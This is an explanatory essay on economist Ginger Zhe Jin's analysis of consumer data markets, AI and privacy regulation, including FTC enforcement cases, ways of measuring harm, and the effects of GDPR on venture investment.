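# Ginger Zhe Jin's views on regulating AI and digital platforms

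## Who Jin is and what she thinks goes wrong in data markets

Ginger Zhe Jin is an economist who studies markets in which one side knows more than the other. In some of her early papers, she and Phillip Leslie wrote about the hygiene grade cards that Los Angeles restaurants display. Since 2017 she has worked on a similar problem with personal data, where buyers cannot see what a seller will later do with their information. The problem bears on AI policy because many AI systems run on such data. Jin took it up while working at the US agency that polices how personal data is used.

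### Career and affiliations

That agency is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Jin joined it as a visiting economist in August 2015 and directed its Bureau of Economics from January 2016 to July 2017, according to her November 2025 curriculum vitae. According to Hoofnagle (2016), a Berkeley legal scholar, the bureau supplies economic analysis for the agency's investigations and rulemakings and studies how government regulation affects businesses and consumers. He suggested that it also examine how firms' information practices had held back the kinds of control that a working market for privacy would need. The trade press had similar hopes, and MLex's *Jin brings consumer protection savvy, online privacy focus* (2016) listed big data, data breaches and internet-connected devices as areas where the agency lacked fresh economic research.

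Jin spent most of her academic career at the University of Maryland, where she started in 2000 and took up the Neil Moskowitz chair in August 2024. She seems to have moved since. The FTC's *Biographies* for a February 2026 workshop still listed the Maryland chair, but a newer profile, Compass Lexecon's *Ginger Jin*, lists her as the Allen and Kelli Questrom Professor at Boston University.

She has also worked for the industry she writes about. She was a senior principal economist at Amazon until May 2020, having started in November 2018 according to her curriculum vitae or January 2019 according to her biographies, and stayed on as a research consultant until August 2024. She advised the Brattle Group, an economic consultancy, from 2021 to February 2025, then became a senior consultant at Compass Lexecon, also an economic consultancy. She is a fellow of the Luohan Academy, a research institute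 that Alibaba set up, and she co-founded Hazel Analytics, a company built on open government data. Her funders include the National Science Foundation, the Sloan Foundation, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth and, from 2023 to 2025, the International Center for Law & Economics. The International Center funded *Artificial Intelligence and Data Policies* (2025), an article Jin wrote with Mengyi Zhong and her frequent co-author Liad Wagman. In it, Jin and Wagman disclose that they have consulted for "a few companies" in the areas it covers, but they don't name them.

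Jin set out her view of what goes wrong in data markets before she joined Amazon. She presented her main statement on AI and privacy at a conference in September 2017, two months after she left the FTC, and circulated it as a working paper in January 2018. She was at Amazon by the time the University of Chicago Press published it in May 2019, and at least one footnote dates from January 2019.

### From one sale to every later use

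Jin's book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Consumer Privacy* (2019) opens with the view that economists took around 1980. By her account, writers such as Richard Posner and George Stigler treated privacy as hidden information within a single transaction. For example, a shopper might hide how much she would pay, a shop its costs, a borrower a low credit score, or a seller a defect. On this view, less privacy can improve efficiency, because technology that reveals what kind of buyer someone is helps match her with the right product.

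Jin does not say this was wrong, but she argues that it stops at the point of sale. Once firms can collect, store and process data cheaply, they can keep using and trading a record from one sale for years. She does not work through a single case, so here is an invented one. A woman buys a blood-pressure monitor from an online shop and types in her name, address and card number. The shop studies the record and later sells it to a data company. A thief breaks into the data company, combines her record with details stolen elsewhere, and claims a tax refund in her name.

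| Step | Who gains | Who loses | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The woman gets the monitor; the shop gets a sale and a record | Nobody yet | Both see the sale; neither knows what the record will be good for later |
| Reuse inside the shop | The shop, which predicts demand better; sometimes the woman, through products that suit her | Possibly the woman, if the shop works out how much she would pay | The shop |
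| Resale | The shop earns a price; the data company gets the record | The woman, who carries more risk and receives nothing for it | The shop and the data company |
| Theft and fraud | The thief | The woman, and the tax office that pays the false claim | The woman sees the fraud but cannot tell whose copy leaked |

**Information asymmetry** means that one side of a deal knows something relevant that the other does not, in this case how personal data will later be used. Jin grants that future use is obscure to both sides at the time of purchase, so the gap is smaller then. It widens afterwards, when the shop finds out what the record is worth and decides what to do with it, while the woman learns nothing. The shop also has a reason not to promise at the start that it will use the data for only one purpose, because that would rule out uses nobody has thought of yet.

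Jin argues that nobody can properly describe later data use at the time of sale, because it changes afterward in ways that depend on the seller and that the buyer can't observe or value. This is her answer to the view that later data use is just another product feature, and that if privacy policies described it clearly, competition would reward the shops that handled data the way buyers like. Being a sophisticated shopper doesn't help much either, because the shop needs a name and a card number to complete the order, or has designed the checkout to require them.

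The result could be what economists call a lemons market, a term that comes from slang for bad used cars. Buyers who cannot tell careful sellers from careless ones will not pay extra for care, so sellers lose the financial incentive to be careful. Jin has limited evidence for this. In a 2010 study of 75 websites, Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley found weaker password rules at some of the largest and most attacked sites, apparently because sites competing for users put convenience first. Jin warns that the sample is too small to represent the market.

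An **externality** is a harm or benefit that someone's action brings to others. The shop can capture most of the gains from the woman's record, by using it or selling it, while the damage from misuse falls mostly on her. She has given the same details to hundreds of sellers, so she cannot trace a fraud to one of them, and a seller who will never be held responsible has reason to collect too much. Jin credits this argument to Peter Swire and Robert Litan (1998) and Andrew Odlyzko (2003), among others. She also notes that externalities can be beneficial. Nationwide data on an infectious disease would help everyone, but a firm that holds one piece of it and earns nothing from the whole may collect and share too little.

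The tax refund in the example comes from her chapter. In 2015 the US tax authority disclosed that intruders had broken into about 100,000 taxpayer accounts. The intruders passed its identity checks with Social Security numbers, birth dates and addresses that they already held or could guess. Jin thinks these details probably came from earlier breaches or the black market, so whichever organisations had lost them paid nothing for this harm.

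Jin's figures on who bears the cost of breaches make it plausible that firms take too little care, but they don't prove it. Sasha Romanosky examined about 12,000 cyber incidents and put the typical cost to the affected firm below $200,000, or roughly 0.4 percent of annual revenue. A Ponemon Institute survey, which measured something different, put the average cost of a data breach at $3.62 million. Jin says both estimates count only the firm's own losses. The FTC alleged that hackers' break-ins at the Wyndham hotel chain in 2008 and 2009 led to more than $10.6 million in fraudulent charges to customers, yet the eventual settlement involved no money. Her chapter cites no measurement of how much data firms would collect if they paid for the harm.

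The **commitment problem** is that a firm can promise to use data carefully when it collects it and break the promise later, because breaches are hard to detect and punish. Jin writes that every seller has an incentive to boast of a friendly data policy at the sale and keep the option of going back on it. Even if the blood-pressure shop had promised never to sell customer records, the woman would have no way to find out that it had sold them.

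Reputation should help here, and Jin concedes that it sometimes does. In February 2015, CNN quoted a passage from Samsung's privacy policy saying that its smart televisions could pass spoken words to a third party. People were alarmed, and Samsung changed the policy. But that case was easy because the policy disclosed the practice, whereas a reporter has no such passage to quote when a firm quietly departs from its policy.

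The courts also offer only weak protection, since they often want what Jin calls a "body on the ground", meaning evidence of an actual harm and some confidence that the firm's practices caused it. Her example is LabMD, a medical testing laboratory that the FTC accused of failing to protect patients' data. The case concerned poor security more than a broken promise, but it raised the same difficulty of proof. In November 2015 an FTC administrative judge dismissed the complaint because the agency's lawyers had not shown that the laboratory's conduct caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, as the FTC's legal test for unfair practices requires. The commissioners reversed the dismissal in July 2016. That November a federal appeals court suspended their order because emotional harm alone, or a low likelihood of harm, might not meet the test even when the data are highly sensitive.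 When Jin wrote, it was still unsettled what kind of harm would be enough.

### What came from the paper with Stivers

Jin and Andrew Stivers, then an economist at the FTC, set out these three problems in a joint paper in July 2017. Jin's chapter adds the argument about AI. She writes that the joint paper covers the problems in more detail but does not link them to AI.

In the earlier paper, *Protecting Consumers in Privacy and Data Security*, Jin and Stivers trace the trouble to the persistence of information. The FTC was used to policing what sellers tell consumers, in advertising for example, but data flow from consumers to sellers and continue to have effects after the sale. This persistence can create the commitment problem and tends to worsen the asymmetry and the externality.

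The paper also distinguishes a privacy outcome from the process that produces it. The outcome is how far the flow and use of someone's information ends up restricted, and the process is all the decisions, by many parties, that lead to it. People disagree about outcomes. Some shoppers are happy for a shop to remember them, while others hate it. Jin and Stivers argue that everyone nevertheless wants some control over the process, so government should protect that control rather than impose its own idea of the right amount of privacy, an approach they call paternalistic. Their argument is attractive, but it depends on consumers being able to use that control. In a later chapter, Jin doubts that they can under notice and choice, the approach in which firms disclose their data practices and consumers decide whether to accept them.

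The two authors left out antitrust and anything beyond domestic commerce, and they described the paper as a first step towards weighing the costs and benefits of privacy policy. They also acknowledged that other starting points, such as property rights in data or privacy as a human right, might be useful.

### AI as threat and as remedy

In Jin's argument, AI matters mainly because it makes data more valuable. As a made-up example, suppose a shop earns $1 by keeping a customer's record, the expected harm to the customer is $20, and the shop expects to bear $2 of that harm. The shop deletes the record because keeping it would lose money. If AI raises the record's value to $5, the shop keeps it and gains $3 after its share of the harm, while the customer faces the other $18. AI also gives a shop that promised to delete the record a stronger incentive to secretly keep it.

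Jin's argument also depends on her assumption that AI raises the expected costs of data as well as the benefits, which is reasonable. If AI raised the record's value to $30 and left the harm at $20, keeping it would produce a net gain for the two of them, even though the customer would still lose. Jin explains information asymmetry least. She says that AI can worsen it, but the reason has to be inferred from an earlier passage, where she expects later uses of data to multiply as the technology improves. There would then be more uses that the buyer cannot foresee.

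Even firms that don't use AI have a reason to hoard data that others might want for their AI, and Jin points out that these stores of data attract thieves. Thieves can use AI too. In 2017, people still had to write the convincing phishing emails that seem to come from a friend and mention private details, and she predicted that scammers would learn to mass-produce them. The prediction has held up well, and by 2025 she, Wagman and Zhong had listed AI-generated phishing and deepfake impersonation among the frauds that existing defences had not kept up with. Most of the evidence in the 2019 chapter, though, concerns ordinary data breaches, and Jin admits that the literature she cites is more about privacy and security than about AI.

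She also sees AI as a possible remedy. It might control who gets access to a database, detect an attack as it begins or even before, or distinguish real posts from fake ones. Her example is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 and Apple has promoted since 2016. Apple adds random noise to each user's information before uploading it, so that it can study users as a group without learning any one user's secret.

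In the simplest version, a firm wants to know how many users have some trait. Each device sends the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4, so a single "yes" is only weak evidence about the user who sent it. If a share *p* of users have the trait, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + *p*/2. When 40 percent of the answers are "yes", the firm can estimate that *p* is about 30 percent. A number called ε (epsilon) describes the strength of the protection. Changing a user's true answer changes the probability of any given report by a factor of at most *e*^ε. Here the factor is 3, so ε is about 1.1. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy, and the privacy losses add up as a device sends more reports.

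The privacy protection therefore depends on how much noise the firm chooses to add. In 2017 Jun Tang and colleagues reverse-engineered Apple's operating systems to find out how much Apple added. They concluded that the privacy loss Apple permitted per day exceeded what theorists consider acceptable, and that the total loss per device might have no upper limit. Apple disputed the results and argued that the feature runs only for users who opt in. An earlier estimate suggested that Google's setting in its Chrome browser was more protective but still outside the most acceptable range. Jin concludes that the dispute casts doubt on the technique, especially on whether its use in practice matches its theoretical potential.

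Differential privacy is a slightly odd example of AI as a remedy, since adding noise to data involves no machine learning, but it illustrates her diagnosis well. Apple's customers could not see the noise setting, and outsiders had to reverse-engineer the software to find it. Opting in doesn't solve this, because users who agree to the feature still don't know how much protection they are getting.

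### The scope of her views

Jin writes about consumer data, digital platforms and the agencies that enforce the rules. Her curriculum vitae lists 98 publications and working papers. Recent ones study technology mergers, Airbnb, AI in parking enforcement, and how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data law in force since May 2018, affected investment in young technology firms. She has also continued to work with the FTC on related questions. In December 2017 she spoke on a panel at its workshop on informational injury, meaning harm to consumers from the misuse or exposure of information about them. In February 2026 she was on the opening panel of its *Workshop on Consumer Injuries and Benefits in the Data-Driven Economy*, which dealt with how to measure such harm and the benefits of data use.

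Jin appears to have published nothing devoted to catastrophic risk from AI or the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The closest she comes is a paragraph in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Policies*, where she and her co-authors cite the Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities by more than 100 researchers. They welcome its idea of using methods from nuclear safety and aircraft flight control to assess harms that have not yet happened. In the same paragraph, they single out safeguards on child protection and fraud for international agreement.

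## Liability, transparency and the choice of policy tools

Jin's main concern is that firms are not fully accountable for the risks they create for consumers' privacy and data security. Jin adds in a footnote that the same is true of non-profit organisations and governments. If firms were accountable for the harm they cause or make more likely, they would have a reason to protect data even when customers cannot monitor them.

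### Three obstacles to accountability

Jin sees three obstacles. Outsiders have trouble observing what a firm does with data. They also struggle to quantify the consequences, especially before a rare but serious event has happened, and to trace harm to one firm's practices when it does occur.

Vizio's smart televisions show how little customers can observe. The FTC alleged that Vizio recorded what people watched second by second, attached demographic details and sold the result to advertisers, while telling customers only that the feature "enables program offers and suggestions". Vizio settled for $2.2 million in February 2017, while Jin was running the Bureau of Economics. Poor data security is even harder to spot, usually coming to light only when a thief or a friendly hacker gets in.

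The consequences are hard to quantify because they vary so much. In a 2014 government survey, people who lost money after someone misused their personal information lost $7,761 on average, but the median loss was $2,000. Lynn Langton, who oversaw the survey, told an FTC workshop in December 2017 that about 30 percent of victims who lost no money still found the experience moderately to severely distressing. She also said that only about 30 percent of identity theft victims had any idea how the thief got their information (FTC transcript, 2017).

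Technology alone would not remove these obstacles. Jin points out that even if a blockchain (a tamper-resistant shared ledger) could track every piece of data and AI could predict every accident, firms would still decide whether to use these tools. A firm might prefer to hide its practices, disclose them vaguely or blame bad luck.

### Wyndham, LabMD and who pays

The breaches at the hotel chain Wyndham affected more than 619,000 consumers and allegedly led to $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, or about $17 per person. Wyndham paid nothing for these charges in the settlement. They total more than 50 times Romanosky's estimate of what a typical cyber incident costs the firm, and Jin thinks this kind of gap between the harm from a breach and its cost to the firm makes firms careless with data.

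The comparison is suggestive, but it sets several breaches at one large company against a typical incident of any kind, and it doesn't include Wyndham's own losses. Payment cards are also a special case, because banks usually cover fraudulent charges, while nobody offers similar protection for a stolen Social Security number. Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity scholar on the 2017 panel, said that card companies and payment networks often sue breached retailers to recover fraud costs. The breached firm therefore bears some of the harm.

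Other studies that Jin cites suggest that firms face little pressure. Share prices fall only slightly and temporarily after a breach, if they fall at all. Rahul Telang and Sriram Somanchi found that bank customers were 3 percentage points more likely to leave within six months of a fraudulent transaction, so a bank can lose business because another firm leaked the data. Romanosky and two colleagues found that the odds of a lawsuit over a breach were six times lower when the firm had offered free credit monitoring. This is only a correlation, but it hints that firms may be able to limit their legal exposure fairly cheaply. Most offer one year of monitoring, though thieves can wait longer to use the data.

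LabMD argued in its defence that nobody had shown tangible harm. That argument works best when harm is slow to appear or hard to trace, and Jin thinks firms are already least accountable in those cases.

The case ended in June 2018, when the federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice, so it did not settle whether intangible harm is enough. It objected that the order required a "reasonable" security programme without specifying what the laboratory had to do or stop doing. Jin's chapter came out eleven months later but still describes the fight as ongoing. The ruling worsens the problem she raises, because it pushes the FTC to specify good security practices, and she doubts that government knows what they are.

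### Measuring harm before anyone can prove it

Jin gave her fullest account of injury at the FTC's informational injury workshop on 12 December 2017. She said she had done little research in the area before joining the FTC and started thinking about it because of the agency's privacy and security cases.

Jin distinguished two views of harm. The *ex post* view counts harm that has already happened, such as the time and money that a victim of identity theft loses. The *ex ante* view counts the increase in risk, even if the harm has not occurred or nobody can trace it to a firm. Jin called the first view "narrow-minded" and argued that relying on it encourages firms to misuse data, since they don't have to account for untraceable harm. If a factory pollutes her neighbourhood and raises her risk of cancer, she said, it should be responsible before she gets cancer. She was one of the millions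 affected by the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit reporting company. She counted the money she had paid to freeze her credit file and the effort of unlocking it whenever she needed credit as harm, although no thief had yet used her data.

Past losses still matter on this view because they are the evidence for future ones. Jin wanted researchers to find out how much victims lose, how many people suffer such losses, how much a firm's practices raise the risk, and how many people those practices expose to it. But she thought the hardest part was attributing harm to a specific firm.

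Jin saw two promising lines of research. In one, researchers from Google, Berkeley and the International Computer Science Institute watched criminal marketplaces for a year and found 1.9 billion usernames and passwords from data breaches. They could identify the companies from which the 20 largest leaks came. This links a breach to a record on the black market, but not yet to a fraud. The other was to use blockchain to track data from one owner to the next, though she said that as an economist she did not know how this would work. This approach seems less promising because a thief has no reason to record a copy in the ledger.

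The *ex ante* view removes the need to wait for a victim, but it doesn't fully solve the tracing problem. Suppose ten firms leak the same Social Security number. Each can argue that its own leak added almost no risk because the other nine had already exposed the number, although the ten leaks together did serious damage. Garrett Glasgow, a consultant on the panel, made a similar point using the example of an oil spill in a bay where 20 other tankers had already run aground. Jin recognised that people whose data are already exposed may see little extra risk in sharing them again, but she did not explain how the firms should divide the responsibility.

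Jin was on the opening panel when the FTC returned to the subject on 26 February 2026, but there is little public record of what she said. The published slides for the panel are by two other speakers, Avinash Collis and Catherine Tucker, and the law firms that summarised the day report no remarks by her. Her 2017 comments are therefore still the best evidence of her view.

Research at the 2026 workshop shows that privacy is still hard to price. In *Quantifying Injuries & Benefits to Consumers*, Collis reported an experiment in which social media users named a price for their data. The median was $750, but 18 percent asked for less than $100 and a quarter asked for more than $10,000, which he took to mean that they did not want to sell. In another study, 40 percent of Americans were willing to pay for a year of privacy from data brokers, at an average of $25.

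Daniel Wood, an FTC economist speaking for himself, explained why using the average cost of data sharing can understate the harm. If a free service promises not to share data and then sells them, the people harmed in his analysis are those who would have stayed away had they known, because sharing costs them more than the service is worth. For example, if the value of the service is spread evenly across users between $0 and $40 and sharing costs everyone $10, a quarter of users are harmed, by $5 on average, which is $1.25 per user across the whole group. If sharing instead costs half the users $20 and the rest nothing, the average cost is still $10 and a quarter of users are still harmed, but they lose $10 on average, so the harm doubles to $2.50 per user across the whole group.

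It is unclear how far the FTC will pursue harm it cannot measure. Perkins Coie's *FTC Signals Renewed Focus on Quantifying Privacy Harms and Benefits* (2026) reports that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked how the agency can establish harm when consumers often don't know how firms collect or make money from their data. Kelley Drye's *FTC's "Measuring Consumer Injuries and Benefits" Workshop* (2026) says the agency will probably favour cases with quantifiable injury, but notes that it had recently brought security cases without putting a precise figure on the harm. These security cases fit Jin's approach better. Two advocacy groups wanted the agency to take a broader view of injury, according to New America's *OTI and EPIC Urge FTC to Recognize the Full Scope* (2026).

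*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that one speaker, the Chicago law professor Omri Ben-Shahar, counts something as an externality only if it hurts bystanders or society at large. In his view, a customer who pays a higher price because of her data has simply made a bad deal. This challenges the basis of Jin's case, because she uses the word for harm that sellers do to their own buyers. Much of what happened to Wyndham's guests might not qualify under his definition. I think this objection matters less than it seems to.

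Wyndham's guests could not see how the company protected their card numbers, so they could not bargain over it. That is a reason to intervene, regardless of what the harm is called.

### Four approaches and her objections

Jin has doubts about applying the model of safety regulation to data practices, though she finds it tempting. Bad data practices resemble bad hygiene at a restaurant or poor maintenance at a nuclear plant, in that customers cannot see them and the damage occurs at random. Governments deal with those problems by regulating conduct directly, requiring restaurants to keep food at a certain temperature and nuclear plants to pass inspections. This approach requires regulators to know which actions are good. Jin doubts that politicians in Washington are the best judges of whether multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, is better than a 20-character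 password, or that they could update the rules with every technical advance.

An example Tucker gave at the 2017 workshop supports Jin. Some breach notification laws made exceptions for encrypted data, and Tucker found that these exceptions led to more breaches. Hospitals concentrated on encryption, and more doctors lost laptops from their cars. Still, Jin's objection is strongest against rules that name a technology. A rule that firms must delete records they no longer need would not go out of date so quickly, and she does not consider such rules. She also had not given up on comparing privacy with other areas of regulation. She ended the 2017 panel by asking for research on what privacy regulators could learn from food safety, drug safety and product liability.

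The FTC's privacy enforcement already relies mainly on notice and choice. Many firms publish privacy notices even where no law requires it, and the FTC can act when their practices depart from the notice. Jin objects that consumers can't use these notices to protect themselves. Most don't read them, and those who do can't evaluate the practices or don't know how to limit the harm. Many firms that depend on data never deal with consumers directly. Practices also change so often that updated notices would overwhelm people.

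Consumers' behaviour alone doesn't show whether they care about privacy. In an experiment by Tucker and two colleagues, MIT students who said they valued privacy gave away their friends' contact details in exchange for pizza. Jin told the 2017 workshop that people might do this because they don't know the risk, because they think the benefit is worth it, or because they assume their data have already leaked. She said these explanations imply very different policies. Clearer notices, for instance, would help only if people don't know the risk.

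She was also sceptical of laws that require firms to tell people about a breach. She wanted states to standardise these laws, but called it "wishful thinking" to expect that embarrassment would make firms improve their security. One survey in her chapter supports her view, as only 11 percent of people stopped dealing with a company after a breach. But she also cites a study by Romanosky, Alessandro Acquisti and Telang, who found that these laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1 percent on average, which suggests that notification helps a little.

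The FTC's current leaders have more faith in consumer choice. Chris Mufarrige, who directs the agency's consumer protection bureau, told the 2026 workshop that the agency's privacy work should support choice within a notice and consent framework. He said earlier attempts to add substantive limits on data use were misguided, according to *FTC Examines Consumer Injuries and Benefits in the Data-Driven Economy*, a summary by the law firm Wiley.

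An advantage of self-regulation is that firms understand their own technology. Jin asks whether they can be trusted to set and enforce their own rules, and cites historical work suggesting that industries may not do so unless government threatens to step in. She therefore sees pressure for government action as a complement to self-regulation. Several organisations have tried to rate firms' data practices but, like everyone else, they struggle to get complete and current information about each firm.

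The last approach is to give people rights over data. Economists tend to treat these as property rights, whereas the European Union treats them as human rights and restricts people's freedom to trade them away. Jin objects first that ownership is often unclear. A self-driving car produces data only when someone uses it, often with help from a navigation service and an insurer, and any of them might claim the data. She also points to music piracy as evidence that clear property rights don't guarantee compliance. If an innovator had to get permission from several owners in advance, some innovations might never happen.

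These objections are stronger against property rights than against the European model. A right to see or erase your data does not require anyone to decide who owns the data. The piracy objection applies to almost any law, including any liability rule Jin might prefer.

### What Jin favours

Jin wants more transparency about how data practices lead to harm, and she wants actual or probable harm to affect firms' incentives directly. Her aim is to help careful firms stand out from careless ones. She does not want to slow down data technology or break up big firms just because they are big and close to an AI breakthrough.

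This is more a general direction than a specific policy. She does not specify whether the incentive should come from fines, damages, taxes or insurance, who would check firms' practices, or how likely a harm must be before a firm has to pay for it. She also leaves open whether Congress, the states or the courts should take the lead.

When Jin wrote, US privacy law consisted of federal laws for sectors such as finance and health care, the FTC's general powers, and state laws that varied widely. Not much has changed at the federal level. *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026), a legal briefing from April, describes an agency that works within its existing authority and looks to Congress for broader rules on AI and privacy. Zweifel-Keegan notes that strict bans and limits are increasingly appearing in state bills. Newsroom America reported that in August 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed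 policy on personalised pricing, which uses personal data to set prices by what each consumer is willing to pay.

### Hoofnagle's criticism of the bureau

Economists in Jin's former bureau at the FTC help decide how much a firm pays for a privacy violation. The agency's lawyers choose the cases, and the economists evaluate them and recommend remedies. Hoofnagle (2018), in *The Federal Trade Commission's Inner Privacy Struggle*, argued that the economists' methods push the recommended payment towards zero in most privacy cases. If a service is free and has no paid version with more privacy, the economists have no market price for what users lost. He also blamed the lawyers' preference for settlements and the FTC's slow procedures.

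According to Hoofnagle, the bureau dismissed surveys, took people's failure to read privacy notices as a sign that they didn't care, and concentrated on what users knew when they signed up. He thought the bureau could find prices for privacy if it looked. About 30 percent of Americans paid between $1.25 and $5.50 a month to keep their phone numbers unlisted. In a survey for a lawsuit, 60 percent of drivers in one state said they would refuse a $50 discount on their licence if it meant letting the state sell their name and address. The state was selling this information for a cent per record.

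Jin's stated views address much of this criticism. She counts risk as harm, so an injury does not have to be a financial loss. She told the 2017 workshop that surveys and observed behaviour should complement each other, even though economists usually trust actions more than words. She does not treat unread notices as proof of indifference. Her account of data markets is about what happens after the sale.

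She made these arguments in public after leaving the bureau, so they don't show that it worked this way while she ran it, or what she recommended in particular cases. Hoofnagle attributed much of the bureau's outlook to long-serving staff. The three economists then responsible for privacy and security cases had all arrived in the 1980s, under chairmen with great faith in free contracts.

Jin doesn't take up two of Hoofnagle's arguments. Hoofnagle complained that the economists had made harm a condition for action even when a firm had plainly broken a rule. Jin broadens the idea of harm but keeps it at the centre. He also wanted the bureau to pay more attention to the other factors that courts consider when they set civil penalties, including the need to take away what a firm gained from breaking the law. His example was Google, which paid $22.5 million for tracking users of Apple's Safari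 browser after promising not to. He considered the fine far too small, given what Google stood to gain and how unlikely it was to be caught. Jin doesn't discuss how large penalties should be, but Hoofnagle's reasoning also applies to her commitment problem, because a firm that expects to get away with most of its broken promises will not be deterred by a penalty that only matches the harm.

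## Trade-offs between privacy, competition and innovation

Rules that make firms more careful with data can also affect how firms compete and which start-ups find investors. Jin has studied these side effects mostly with co-authors, most often Liad Wagman, now at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute.

### Where antitrust meets consumer protection

Governments usually keep antitrust and consumer protection separate. Antitrust deals mainly with how firms treat each other, for example when one buys or excludes a rival, while consumer protection deals with how they treat their customers. In *Big Data at the Crossroads of Antitrust and Consumer Protection*, Jin and Wagman (2021) accept that this separation made sense in classical markets, where the two fields rarely overlapped. They argue that big data makes the fields overlap, so they sometimes support each other and sometimes conflict.

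Jin and Wagman draw their evidence from enforcement cases in which action in one field affected the other. They attribute these spillovers to four market failures, according to Spiegel and Waldfogel (2020) in *Introduction to the Special Issue of Information Economics and Policy*. Two of these, asymmetric information and externalities, also appear in Jin's own chapter. The other two are market power, because a platform may hold data that newcomers need, and bounded rationality, because consumers face more information than they can process. Jin and Wagman also argue that data can turn any product into a credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it. For example, the woman who bought the blood-pressure monitor can tell whether it works, but not what the shop did with her record.

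Legal scholars have described similar overlaps. In *The New Antitrust/Data Privacy Law Interface*, Douglas (2021) imagines a merger between two web browser companies that compete to offer better privacy. Blocking the merger could protect both competition and privacy. Competition agencies increasingly accept this reasoning. The International Competition Network (2024), a network of these agencies, describes privacy as a potentially important part of competition.

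Douglas illustrates the conflict between privacy and competition with a lawsuit between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that copied data from LinkedIn profiles to run its workforce analytics software. LinkedIn cut off hiQ's access and said hiQ was violating users' privacy settings. hiQ replied that LinkedIn was planning a similar product and wanted to get rid of a rival. A federal appeals court upheld a preliminary order that let hiQ keep its access. Douglas finds the ruling hard to reconcile with the FTC's cases against platforms that ignored their users' privacy settings. Jin and Wagman end their article with a reasonable call for more economic research, but it doesn't help a judge who has to decide a case like this one.

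### When competition hurts and when it helps

A study of password rules at 75 websites suggests that more competition can make security worse. Jin suggests that when customers want both security and convenience, firms favour whichever is easier for customers to see and judge. She thinks this probably also explains why few firms had adopted multifactor authentication.

But she also describes a case where competition seems to have helped privacy. Apple's iOS 8 gave users more control over what apps could access, and in 2015 Google added similar controls to Android. Users could now decide on a permission, such as camera access, when an app first requested it, instead of granting every permission at installation. Competition probably does more for privacy when users can see the protection, as they can with these prompts but not with the security of a website's database.

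Jin also thinks the effect of AI on pricing is ambiguous. A shop could use AI to predict the most each customer would pay and charge that amount. But if several firms can make the same prediction, they will compete for the customer and push the price down. Predictions are also imperfect, so some people will pay less than before and others will pay more. In the long run, AI may cut firms' costs, for example by improving how they manage stock, and help them develop products that suit their customers better.

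In an invented example of imperfect prediction, a shop with no costs has five customers, two of whom would pay up to $8, one up to $6 and two up to $3. If the shop has to set a single price, it earns the most at $6, making $18 from three sales. Suppose AI can identify the two $8 customers but can't tell the other three apart. The shop then charges those two $8 and everyone else $3, and earns $25. Each $8 customer pays $2 more than before, the $6 customer pays $3 less, and the two $3 customers, who used to go without, can now buy. Overall, the customers are $1 worse off and the shop is $7 better off. Whether this is an improvement depends, as Jin says, on how much weight society gives to each group.

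Some later research supports her caution. *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Privacy Regulation for Consumer Marketing* (2025), a review of marketing research, reports that personalised pricing lowered prices for more than 60 percent of one online human resources platform's customers, mainly the smallest businesses. But documented examples are still scarce. Jin's argument about competition is also weakest where one platform has data that nobody else has, one of the problems she and Wagman describe.

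### Venture investment after the GDPR

Jin's main evidence on innovation comes from a series of studies of venture investment, which is money invested in young companies in return for part ownership. The first results appeared in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018), six months after the GDPR took effect. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, welcomed them as confirmation that the law would hold European firms back. ITIF's summary, *Venture Capital Invested in EU Technology Firms Has Fallen* (2018), put the fall at more than 50 percent.

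The journal version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), compares EU ventures with those in the United States and the rest of the world. The data cover almost a year after the law took effect, according to INFORMS, the journal's publisher. Jia, Jin and Wagman found that EU ventures made fewer deals and raised less money relative to the others, especially if they were new, relied on data or sold to consumers. The effects were much smaller between the law's adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* reports a 36 percent relative fall in investment.

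A follow-up with Mario Leccese asks which investors pulled back. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, used 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019. They compared 24 European countries, including Britain, with the 50 US states and the District of Columbia, month by month. In simplified form, their model is:

expected deals = exp(place + month + economic conditions + β₁ × EU after adoption + β₂ × EU after start)

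The place term accounts for lasting differences between places such as France and Ohio, and the month term accounts for changes that affect both Europe and the United States. β₂ therefore measures how much European deals changed relative to American ones after the law took effect. A β₂ of −0.231, for example, multiplies expected deals by *e*^−0.231, or about 0.79, a fall of roughly 21 percent.

They found that the number of European deals led by US investors fell by 20.63 percent and the money in them fell by 13.15 percent. Deals led by European investors fell by 12.98 percent and the money in them by 4.50 percent, but neither of these declines was statistically significant. US investors led about 1.5 deals a month in the average European country over the whole period, so a 21 percent fall means each country lost roughly one deal every three months. Some US investors still took part by joining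 deals that Europeans led. The probability that a deal had both European and US investors rose by about 37 percent.

Jia and colleagues' explanation is that the law made European start-ups harder to assess, particularly from far away. Investors didn't know which products complied or what it would cost to fix the others. Start-ups often relied on large platforms' plans for complying, but many platforms announced theirs only around the time the law took effect.

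These studies are good evidence that the GDPR reduced investment in European ventures. European and US deals followed similar trends until about the time the law took effect, then diverged. The size of the effect is less certain because investors can move money from Europe to the United States, which widens the gap between them. Suppose each has 100 deals and investors move ten from Europe to the United States. Europe now has 90 and the United States 110, so Europe is 18 percent behind although it lost only 10 percent of its deals. MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* quotes Jia, Jin and Wagman as saying it is unclear whether the missing money went to US ventures or whether investors were reluctant to invest anywhere. The comparison can also understate the effect, because US firms that serve people in the EU have to follow the GDPR too.

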